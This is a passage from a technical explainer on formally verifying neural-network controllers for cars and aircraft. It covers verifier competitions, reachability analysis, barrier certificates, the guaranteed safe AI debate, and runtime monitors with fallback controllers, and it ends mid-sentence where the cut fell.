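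A verification method is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. Computing linear bounds once, without splitting, is incomplete because it may end with "unknown". Splitting on units can be complete for ReLU networks, because once every unit is fixed as positive or negative, the network is linear and a standard linear programming algorithm can decide whether the property holds. The brake network has four patterns of positive and negative units, of which only three can occur. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

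An incomplete method can still be sound, because a result of "unknown" is never a false assurance. A complete method also returns no answer if it runs out of time.

### Reluplex and the NP-completeness result

Before 2017, specialised tools could handle networks with about 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex, a complete method, raised this limit to the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network. It extends the simplex algorithm for linear programming by letting the values assigned to a ReLU's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function, then repairing them. It splits a unit into two cases only after several repairs. Often, only about 10% of the units needed splitting.

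It was still slow. Checking one property took about 110 hours for 41 networks and timed out on four more, and checking another took 50 hours for a single network.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known method can find one or rule one out in reasonable time in every case. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

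The reason is that a network can represent a logic puzzle. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 (false) or 1 (true). The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. A network can add up many such expressions, one for each condition in the puzzle, and use a few more units to exclude inputs other than 0 and 1. The puzzle then has a solution exactly when the sum can reach the number of conditions, and deciding whether such puzzles have a solution is NP-complete.

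### The state of the tools

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 cases, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The limits averaged about 140 seconds.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 cases (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The year before, it had settled 2,575 of 2,699 cases (95%) on a smaller set of benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

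The next table shows its 2026 results on five benchmarks.

| Task of the network | Weights | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Distance to a car in generated images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Recognising digits and small photographs | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
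| Sorting small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within a limit of 116 seconds per case, so work that once took days now takes at most minutes. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows engineers how to check these properties in MATLAB, a common engineering program. MATLAB has supported α,β-CROWN since its first release of 2026.

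The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million weights, yet α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its cases in 2025. Some of those cases allowed only a single pixel to change. The overall share of 94% also depends on the choice of cases. Nearly a third of the cases involve sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights, while the organisers of some image benchmarks removed the easy cases beforehand.

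SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It settled 1,551 cases, about half as many as the winner. On ACAS Xu, it settled 92 of the 186 cases.

Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 cases. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

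### Wrong answers

Verifiers have bugs. In 2026 the organisers counted 955 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from a new tool called Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Agate's developer had introduced a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples, so most of its errors were probably not false proofs of safety. The organisers counted none for Vibecheck or the third-placed tool, PyRAT. But they usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

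One benchmark avoids this problem by using properties that its designers know to be false, with counterexamples that are hard to find. In 2025, NeuralSAT incorrectly verified 12 of these 50 properties, and another tool, CORA, incorrectly verified 18.

Running several independently written verifiers helps, though they may share mistakes. A better remedy is to make each verifier write out its proof in enough detail for a much simpler program to check, so that only the checker has to be correct. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal for the competition.

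### Cost and training for verifiability

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and practical networks are often much easier to verify. But the difficulty depends on a network's weights as well as the function it computes. One of the competition's benchmarks rewrites a network into another that computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. In certified training, the training program bounds the worst output that any small change to a training example could cause, and adjusts the weights to improve that bound. The resulting network tends to have tighter bounds and to need fewer splits during verification.

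This usually lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for image classifiers trained this way and verified with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The images are small photographs in ten classes, and each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to the stated amount.

| Allowed change | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Proved correct under all allowed changes | Timed out |
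| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 | Wider | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

With an allowed change of 2, the wider network was slightly more accurate but harder to verify. The networks trained for larger changes rarely caused a timeout, but they misclassified more than 40% of unchanged photographs, which would be unacceptable for driving.

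Computing time seems a much smaller obstacle for controllers with a few physical inputs. The following car's braking network has three inputs and 353 weights, far fewer than an ACAS Xu network has, so current tools should be able to prove or disprove most properties of it quickly.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat the network as a function of exact real numbers. The computer in the car typically uses 32-bit floating-point numbers and rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. If it calculates 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right, it gets 0, because 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 8 apart. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. A network that satisfies a property in exact arithmetic could therefore violate it when deployed.

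The differences are usually tiny in practice, but Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer and not on another. In 2026 the organisers responded by checking every counterexample with one fixed version of the software. If a counterexample missed a true violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not use that result to reject another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdict reproducible but does not settle which verdict is right in borderline cases.

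The verifier's own calculations also contain rounding errors. Reluplex checked its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if necessary, but its developers did not claim that this guaranteed soundness. PyRAT accounts for rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor.

To allow for rounding in the deployed network, the engineer can prove a slightly stronger property than the one required. Rounding normally changes the result of a single 32-bit operation by at most about six parts in 100 million, so the engineer can bound the total error and use that bound as a safety margin. If the brake command must stay below 1.1 and the proof shows that it never exceeds 1 in exact arithmetic, rounding would have to add at least 0.1 to cause a violation. This method works well for small networks with moderate weights. It fails if the required property barely holds, or if large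 weights amplify the errors so much that the margin becomes impractical.

### Nobody can specify a pedestrian

A more basic problem with camera-based controllers is specifying what to prove. The ACAS Xu properties are easy to write down because each input is a distance, an angle or a speed. For a camera, the corresponding property would be "for every image that contains a pedestrian, the network reports a pedestrian". Proving it would require defining the set of all such images in terms of pixel values. Nobody knows how to write that definition, and if one existed, it might be enough to detect pedestrians without a trained network.

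Researchers mostly prove local robustness instead. They take an image x₀ with a known label and show that the network gives the same label for every image in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than ε. This property is precise, and proving it rules out some real failures, such as those caused by slight sensor noise, but it covers very little of what a camera will record. If a pedestrian in a dark coat moves one pixel sideways against a white wall, some pixels change from nearly black to nearly white, which is far more than an ε of 2 or 8 on a scale of 255 allows.

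Some benchmarks come closer to real conditions. One checks that an object detector still finds the same object in a 52-by-52-pixel image after any small change to the pixels. Another covers camera movements, but these are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. For traffic signs, α,β-CROWN settled 43 of 45 cases in 2025, and in all 43 it found a small change that made the network misread the sign. The networks in that benchmark were a simplified type whose weights mostly take one of two values, so other networks may do better.

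With a modular design, an engineer can avoid part of the problem by proving that the braking controller acts correctly whenever the estimated gap is within, say, 5 metres of the true gap. The engineer must still estimate from tests how often the vision stage makes a larger error, and that estimate has the same limits as any other test result.

A more ambitious approach replaces the camera with a generative network that draws images. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark based on a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings, and produces an image. The controller turns that image into a steering command. Because the combined network has only four inputs, verification tools avoid the difficulties of handling thousands of pixels, and engineers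 can state properties in terms of position and heading. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 60 cases, proving the property in 59 and disproving it in one. The properties required the steering command to stay close to a simple linear approximation, which later analysis can use in place of the network.

The proof then covers only images that the generator can produce. Two numbers can't describe everything that varies on a taxiway, and if the generator never produces images of wet tarmac at dusk, the proof doesn't apply to those conditions. Engineers again have to establish by testing whether the generator's images match those from a real camera closely enough.

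## Proofs about the controller and the machine it steers

A network can give the right output for every input in a given range while the aircraft it steers still gets into danger. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) gives the ACAS X networks as an example. Several groups had verified properties of these networks without modeling the aircraft, but later work found flight paths on which the networks lead to near mid-air collisions.

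A proof about the closed loop can either enclose every state the machine can reach or use a certificate, which is a function of the state whose properties rule out failure.

### Reachability analysis

The reachable set contains all states the closed loop can enter from a given set of starting states. A reachability tool encloses this set one controller decision at a time.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, include a cruise control system among their test cases. A network with five layers of 20 units sets a car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The car ahead starts to brake, with a commanded deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds, which makes 52 metres at 30 metres per second. The analysis goes as follows:

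1. Enclose the starting states. The gap is between 79 and 100 metres, the car's own speed between 30 and 30.2 metres per second, and the speed of the car ahead between 32 and 32.2.
2. Bound the network's output over this box, for example with linear bounds. Suppose the commanded acceleration turns out to lie between −0.5 and 0.5 metres per second squared.
3. Push the box through the equations of motion for 0.1 seconds, allowing for every command in that range. The car ahead is 1.8 to 2.2 metres per second faster, so the gap grows to between 79.18 and 100.22 metres. The tool also encloses the states between the two decisions, so that it can't miss a brief violation.
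4. Repeat from the new box, 50 times in all.

If no state in any of these sets breaks the rule, the controller is safe for the five seconds. All four tools in the comparison completed this proof in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds.

The test is easy, though. A car that ignored the one ahead and held its speed would still have a gap of at least 67 metres after five seconds. In the worst case, it would break the rule after about 6.6 seconds and crash after about ten. The proof does show that the network never accelerates enough to break the rule within five seconds, but a ten-second horizon would be a much harder test.

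### How over-approximation makes a proof fail

Suppose a steering network corrects 5% of the car's deviation from the middle of the lane at each decision. A deviation of x becomes x − 0.05x, or 0.95x. If the car starts within 10 centimetres of the middle, it is within 9.5 centimetres after one decision.

A crude tool bounds the correction separately, between −0.5 and 0.5 centimetres, and adds it to any deviation up to 10 centimetres. It gets a bound of 10.5 centimetres because it pairs the largest deviation with a correction in the wrong direction, a combination that never occurs. The enclosure grows by 5% with each decision. After 100 decisions it extends 13 metres to each side, while the true deviation is under a millimetre.

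Linear bounds avoid this mistake, but some error remains because the true set has a complicated shape and the tool has to enclose it in a simpler one. If the motion turns a square set of states by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is 41% wider than the square, and the next step starts from that box. This is called the wrapping effect.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured the growth for a simulated rover by computing the set of states from which it could hit an obstacle. The set from NNV, a widely used tool, was 1.9 times as large as the set from their own method for a horizon of half a second, and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. Their method computes the worst-case safety margin at every point of a grid. With 100 values per variable, the rover's three variables need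 a million points, but a drone with twelve variables would need 10²⁴.

If the enclosure touches the unsafe region, the proof fails, even when the true set is far from that region. The tool can then split the starting set, as in branch and bound.

The analysis can also run both forward and backward. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) work forward from the starting set for most of the horizon and backward from the unsafe or goal states for the rest. For a simple car model with four variables and 50 steps, this cut the time for each property from 19–49 minutes to 4–7 minutes. It took longer than forward analysis alone on an easier system, and results were mixed on one with six variables.

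### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify closed loops. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, some with several controllers or starting conditions. The table shows some of the results, with the time each proof took. "Unsafe" means the tool found a run that breaks the specification, and a dash means the report gives no result.

| Test case | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
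| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | – | not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | undecided |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | unsafe | 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | undecided | 67 s | – | 825 s |
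| Double pendulum, second controller | 4 | unsafe | unsafe | – | unsafe |
| Airplane | 12 | unsafe | unsafe | – | unsafe |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | undecided | – | – | undecided |

The two navigation controllers have the same size, two layers of 64 units, and both steer a simulated robot past an obstacle to a goal within six seconds. The developers updated the second controller's weights using whole sets of states instead of single states. CORA verified the second about 180 times faster than the first. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, had to split the starting positions into 640 pieces for the first controller and only 25 for the second. Training for verifiability seems to help even more when the proof covers both the controller and the machine than when it covers a network alone, presumably because loose bounds compound at every decision.

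No tool is best on every problem. CORA proved the drone controller safe in half a minute, while CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when the range of each starting variable was 100 times narrower.

In the docking case, a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it gets closer to its target. CORA's simulated runs all looked stable, but the enclosure it computed grew explosively over the 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting set probably contributes too, because in its worst corner the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so even a slight over-approximation crosses the limit. JuliaReach completed the proof when the range of starting speeds was half as wide.

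The tools also proved several controllers unsafe. When the airplane starts with every variable at its highest value, it leaves the permitted region within seven decisions. In a vertical version of ACAS X, an aircraft descends towards another about 130 feet below and must stay more than 100 feet away. CORA and CROWN-Reach found violations in five of eight combinations of descent rate and pilot response.

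A system can receive an "unsafe" verdict even if its network is not at fault. At the two fastest descent rates, no advice could have worked from some starting heights. If the aircraft starts 129 feet above the other and descends at 25.5 feet per second, even the strongest climb the model allows brings it within 99.5 feet of the other after two seconds.

The pendulum results depend on the timing assumptions. Three tools modelled the controller as designed, with a new decision every 0.05 seconds, and proved it safe. Immrax can only model a network that reacts continuously, and under that assumption the same controller violates its specification.

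None of the controllers has more than a thousand units or twelve inputs, although verifiers can handle far larger networks when they check the network without the machine it controls. The set of proved, disproved and undecided cases had hardly changed since 2025.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A reachability proof usually covers a few seconds. Certificates can cover unlimited time because their conditions concern a single step from every state in a region. If no step leads out of a safe region, a system that starts inside it stays there.

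A Lyapunov function V shows that a system settles at a target state. Li and colleagues require V to be zero at the target, positive everywhere else in the region, and smaller after each step. For the car that corrects 5% of its deviation x at each step, V(x) = x² works because each step reduces V from x² to 0.9025x².

A barrier certificate B shows that a system never enters an unsafe region. It has to meet three conditions:

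- B(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≥ 0 now, then B is still at least 0 after the next step.

Suppose gusts also push the car by up to 1 centimetre per decision, the car starts within 10 centimetres of the middle, and deviations above 30 centimetres are unsafe. The function B(x) = 10 − |x| fails the third condition, because a car at 10 centimetres can move to 9.5 + 1 = 10.5. With B(x) = 25 − |x|, a car within 25 centimetres of the middle will be at most 23.75 + 1 = 24.75 centimetres from it after the next decision, so all three conditions hold and the car stays safe forever.

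Counterexample-guided training automates this trial and error. A learner proposes a certificate, often a neural network, and a verifier searches for a state that violates a condition. If the verifier finds one, like the 10 centimetres above, the learner adds it to its training data and tries again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no such state exists. The learner can adjust the controller along with the certificate. Failing to find a certificate doesn't show that the controller is unsafe.

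The verifier has been the bottleneck. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) checks a related kind of certificate, which shows that at every state in the region some permitted action keeps the system inside. Engineers also use these certificates, called control barrier functions, to correct a controller's actions during operation. Because time is continuous in this setting, the method needs bounds on the network's gradient as well as its value. It divides the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents and applies branch and bound to them.

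They verified a certificate with two layers of 64 units in 1.7 seconds on a graphics card from 2016, while the general-purpose solver dReal took 635 seconds. A certificate with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units took them 145 seconds, and dReal ran out of time on it. Their hardest case had only two layers of 64 units but required 36 minutes and three million pieces, so the difficulty of verification doesn't depend only on the certificate's size.

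### Certificates for random disturbances

If gusts have no firm upper limit, no barrier certificate of this kind exists, but a proof can still bound the probability of failure. The proof uses a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value. The certificate V must never be negative, must be at least K at every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from any other state. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most V(x₀)/K, where x₀ is the starting state. If V may rise by up to c per step on average, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most (V(x₀) + cn)/K.

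Suppose the gusts are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. With V(x) = x², the average rise is at most 1 per step and K is 30² = 900. For a car that starts in the middle of the lane, the bound on the probability of leaving the safe region within a minute is 600/900, or 67%, which is too high to be useful.

With V(x) = e^(0.04x²), c is about 0.063 and K is e³⁶, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. The bound for a whole hour is then about 5 × 10⁻¹³.

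Both proofs are correct, and the second beats the airliner target by a factor of 2,000. But that margin depends almost entirely on the assumption that the gusts follow a normal distribution, which practically rules out a gust that pushes the car 40 centimetres. If one gust in a million did so, the car would leave the safe region about once every 28 hours.

### Differential dynamic logic

Teuber and colleagues' method, VerSAILLE, divides the proof into a part about physics and a part about the network. The physics part uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with differential equations. An engineer first writes a control envelope, a rule for which actions are acceptable in each state, then uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that any controller obeying the rule is safe. The proof covers a loop that repeats any number of times, so the safety guarantee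 has no time limit.

In their cruise control example, the car ahead drives at constant speed. If the following car closes in at speed v and can brake at rate B, it needs v²/(2B) metres to avoid a collision. The envelope always permits full braking, but it permits other accelerations only if enough room to brake will remain at the next decision.

The network part then requires checking that, in every state from which the car can still stop in time, the network chooses an action within the envelope. A network verifier can do this without tracking the car over time. The condition contains squared terms, which most verifiers can't handle, so Teuber and colleagues developed a second method that breaks it down into linear questions without losing completeness. They applied the approach to cruise control, ACAS X and steering under uncertainty. The closed-loop tools they compared it with could not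 give guarantees for unlimited time because of over-approximation.

The drawback is that a person has to find the envelope. This is a textbook exercise for two cars in one lane, but it is hard for a machine whose safe manoeuvres nobody can describe with a formula.

### Contraction and repair

A contraction certificate shows that any two paths of the closed loop get closer together, so a vehicle that starts off course converges to its planned path. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) trained a controller and such a certificate together for a drone with ten state variables. The training program computes guaranteed bounds at every step and adjusts both networks until the proof succeeds, which took 644 seconds.

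The certified region covers positions within 10 metres of the centre along each axis, speeds of up to 5 metres per second along each axis, and tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. Within it, the distance to the planned path, as measured by the certificate, halves about every seven seconds. But Harapanahalli and colleagues did not prove that the drone stays in the region, and some simulated flights left it before returning. They also set no limit on how strongly the controller can act, although real motors have limits.

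When a proof fails, developers can try to repair the controller. Blocking the last action before a crash is often too late, because a car may already be going too fast to stop. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) search backward from the failure for an earlier decision, when a safe action was still available. They change the controller's action at that point and verify the whole closed loop again.

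One kind of learned controller divides the state space into many small cells and takes one fixed action in each. Its output is trivial to bound, and repairing one cell leaves all the others unchanged. The table gives results for controllers of this kind.

| Task | State variables | Repair | Time | Proved safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control, five controllers | 2 | about 13% of cells | 19 seconds on average | for unlimited time |
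| Spacecraft docking, three controllers | 4 | 0, 5 and 3,309 cells | 15 to 65 minutes | until docked |
| Car passing two obstacles | 4 | 39 cells | 42 seconds | until the goal |

The cruise control proofs hold for unlimited time because the reachable set eventually stops growing. The docking proofs cover more than 850 decisions and a larger starting region than the competition's, but they do not settle the competition's case, which has a different controller.

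Before the repair, the car had completed 1,000 simulated runs without a failure, but the verifier still found a possible collision after three decisions, in states that the runs almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the danger was real or came from over-approximation. They also retrained the cruise-control controllers with a penalty for unsafe behaviour. None of the retrained controllers was safe in every test run, and in some cases performance dropped sharply.

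### What the proofs take for granted

All of these proofs apply to a real machine only as far as the equations describe it accurately. The competition's airplane model sets mass and gravity to 1 and treats aerodynamic forces as part of what the controller commands. It is a good test for software, but its results have little to do with any actual aircraft.

Small errors in a model can matter too. Suppose an engineer proves a braking controller safe for a car that can decelerate at 8 metres per second squared. If the car is closing on a slower one at 20 metres per second, the proof allows the controller to wait until the gap is 25 metres before braking. On a wet road where the car can decelerate at only 4, it needs 50 metres and hits the car ahead at a relative speed of 14 metres per second. The engineer can prove safety for the whole range from 4 to 8, but unless the controller can measure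 the grip, it then has to drive on dry roads as if they were wet.

The same applies to the limits on disturbances. In the lane example, gusts that move the car by up to 1 centimetre per decision can push it at most 20 centimetres off centre in the long run. If they move it by up to 2 centimetres, they can push it as far as 40 centimetres off centre, and the car can become unsafe. These limits usually come from measurements, so they have the same statistical problems as testing.

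Most of the proofs also assume that the controller knows the true state. Lin and colleagues drop this assumption for an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. They assume instead that the estimation error always takes the worst value within a limit, and ask how large that limit can be before the aircraft might leave the runway within 20 seconds.

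The proof succeeds for limits that cover up to 99.68% of the errors in a set of simulated test images. The remaining errors, about one in 310, exceed those limits. A single one would probably do no harm, since the analysis assumes the worst allowed error at every moment. But a dirty lens could cause many in a row, and the test images may not include dirty lenses.

Adjusting how strongly the aircraft reacts to each estimate produced controllers that tolerate slightly larger errors. For the rover, Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 random error sequences from each starting point, but this sampling missed many unsafe states that worst-case analysis found.

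### The guaranteed safe AI debate

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this style of argument to AI systems in general. Systems would come with high-assurance quantitative guarantees built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the cruise control test, the world model is the equations for the two cars, the specification is the minimum gap, and the verifier is a tool such as CORA.

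The guarantee may be a bound on a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues describe grades of rigour for each component, such as world models that range from learned simulators nobody can inspect to models that experts have audited or derived from physics. They argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for very capable systems, which may behave differently in untested situations.

Critics doubt that anyone can supply the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, so we can at best hope for guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. A few equations can describe two cars in one lane, but nobody has equations for the children, dogs, roadworks and drunk drivers on a city street.

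One reply is that the model only has to include everything people might do, without predicting what they will do. This makes the model easier to get right but the controller very cautious. A car at 14 metres per second needs about two seconds to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the model lets pedestrians run at 10 metres per second in any direction, the car has to slow down for anyone within 20 metres of its path, which on most city streets means all the time. For the car to drive at a normal speed, its designers must assume that people rarely jump into the road, and then the guarantee depends on how rarely they do.

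Defenders also point out that a system can compare the model's predictions with its observations and switch to a safe mode when the two disagree. This works if the disagreement shows up early enough and a safe mode exists. Stopping is a safe mode for a taxiing aircraft, but not for one in flight.

They also expect AI to help by writing much of the models and proofs. This has started on a small scale. Kresse and colleagues used generative AI to help write their proofs and to derive first versions of the formulas that enclose their vehicles' motion, which they then checked.

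Two of the proposal's authors have since contributed to the work described above, Alessandro Abate to the barrier function and repair methods and Clark Barrett to the combination of forward and backward analysis. This work improved the verifier, but the researchers always started from known equations, with at most four state variables in the repair experiments and six in Barrett's. The critics' objection is about the world model, so faster verifiers don't resolve it. The objection is much weaker for machines in confined settings with well-understood physics, such as a docking spacecraft.

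## Monitors, fallback controllers and redundancy

Engineers can also certify the components around the network instead of proving the network itself safe. A runtime monitor checks the network during operation, and a fallback controller takes over when the network is about to put the machine in danger. Only the monitor, the fallback controller and the code that switches control need strong evidence that they work correctly, and all three can be short conventional programs.

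### The Simplex architecture

In one design, an advanced controller that nobody fully trusts runs the machine while a simpler, trusted one stands by. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace this design to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and others proposed in 1998.

The monitor has to switch while the fallback controller can still recover. Suppose a network drives a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry, and the fallback controller brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which stops the car in 25 metres. The monitor checks every tenth of a second. In the worst case, the network accelerates at 3 metres per second squared until the next check. The car then covers 2 metres, reaches 20.3 metres per second and needs another 25.8 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch if the gap is below 27.8 metres. If it waited until the gap was 20 metres, the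 car would hit the lorry at about 9 metres per second.

The monitor generally leaves the network in charge only if the fallback controller could still keep the machine safe after one more cycle of the network's worst action. Engineers can use reachable sets or barrier certificates to compute the states from which the fallback controller can do this. The safety proof is then about the fallback controller and the plant, so it does not depend on the network's size, but the equations describing the plant must be correct.

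### A standard for runtime assurance

Aerospace engineers call this approach runtime assurance. Between 2015 and 2017, NASA tested monitors that kept small drones from hitting the ground, kept them inside a permitted area or forced them to land. The work led the standards body ASTM to write standard F3269, first published in 2017. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote it with unmanned aircraft in mind, and one of its examples is a machine-learning autopilot.

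Besides the Simplex parts, the standard includes an input manager that checks sensor data before the monitor uses them. Nagarajan and colleagues explain two of the main requirements. First, the parts around the network must reach the assurance level that the network's task requires, so if that task is safety-critical, the monitor must meet the highest level. Second, every operating point must have both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the developer must build it or forbid operation there.

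The second requirement can greatly shrink the operating domain. Braking is a good recovery when a lorry is 100 metres away, but it cannot stop a car travelling at 14 metres per second in time if a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead. A designer who took the requirement literally would therefore have to make the car crawl past parked vans.

In return, developers can keep changing the network after certification, because the safety argument rests on the other parts of the system. ASTM lists rapid design changes after certification as one of the benefits. This matters more for a learned controller than for ordinary software, because retraining may change every weight and undermine earlier test results.

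### Barrier-function filters

A Simplex switch is abrupt. A filter based on a control barrier function changes the network's command as little as it can. Let the plant follow ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action. Vertovec and colleagues require that in every state with B(x) ≥ 0, some permitted u satisfies

∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which B changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may fall quickly while it is large, but it has to stop falling when it reaches zero, so the machine never leaves the region where B ≥ 0. At each moment, the filter solves a small optimization problem to find which permitted action u meeting this condition minimises (u − u_net)², where u_net is the network's command.

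Take the car and the stationary lorry again, with gap d, speed v and acceleration u. The engineer wants the car to stop at least 5 metres short and counts on braking at 6 metres per second squared. A suitable function is B = d − 5 − v²/12, where v²/12 is the stopping distance. B changes at the rate −v − vu/6. With α(B) = B, the condition becomes

u ≤ −6 + 6B/v.

The filter therefore passes on the lower of the network's command and this limit. The table shows what happens if the network commands the car to hold a speed of 20 metres per second. Each row assumes the car is still travelling at that speed.

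| Gap (m) | B (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) | Command sent (m/s²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 61.7 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 60 | 21.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 50 | 11.7 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 45 | 6.7 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| 38.3 | 0 | −6.0 | −6.0 |

The filter starts to act at 58.3 metres and does nothing if the network brakes early enough. The condition assumes continuous control, but a car that decides ten times a second moves 2 metres between decisions at this speed, so the engineer has to add a margin.

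Barriers can also conflict. Suppose another car is following so closely that a second barrier forbids braking harder than 3 metres per second squared. If the controlled car is travelling at 20 metres per second when the gap ahead falls below 48.3 metres, no action satisfies both barriers, so the designer must decide beforehand which one takes priority.

### Ground-collision avoidance and the X-62A

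The best-known system of this kind is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16s in 2014. The untrusted controller is the pilot, who may black out in a hard turn or fail to notice terrain ahead. The system keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity. If that path comes too close to the ground on a stored terrain map, the system flies the manoeuvre.

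A jet recovering from a 45-degree dive at 250 metres per second, with a pull-up acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, loses about 460 metres in the pull-up, plus about 180 metres for every second it needs to roll upright first. The designers still made the system act late, because pilots often fly low on purpose and would turn off a system that kept interrupting them.

In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness, and the F-16 dived at close to the speed of sound until the system pulled it up. This is unusually direct evidence that the system prevents crashes, since the jet would almost certainly have crashed without it. The Air Force and the manufacturer credit the system with saving about ten aircraft, but that count doesn't show what share of dangerous dives the system misses.

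Between December 2022 and September 2023, agents trained by reinforcement learning flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The flights included close-range dogfights against a crewed F-16. Software around the agent could disconnect it when the aircraft exceeded set limits, and safety pilots on board could disconnect it by hand. DARPA reported that the pilots never had to do so during the dogfights.

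Even if none of the 21 flights had had an intervention, the true rate could still be as high as one intervention in seven flights, the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the testing, so the flights didn't all test the same system.

### When the network and its monitor fail together

Suppose a network fails dangerously 10⁻⁴ times per hour and its monitor misses one failure in a thousand. If the misses are independent of whatever caused the failure, dangerous failures get through at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If 1% of the network's failures also defeat the monitor, the rate is

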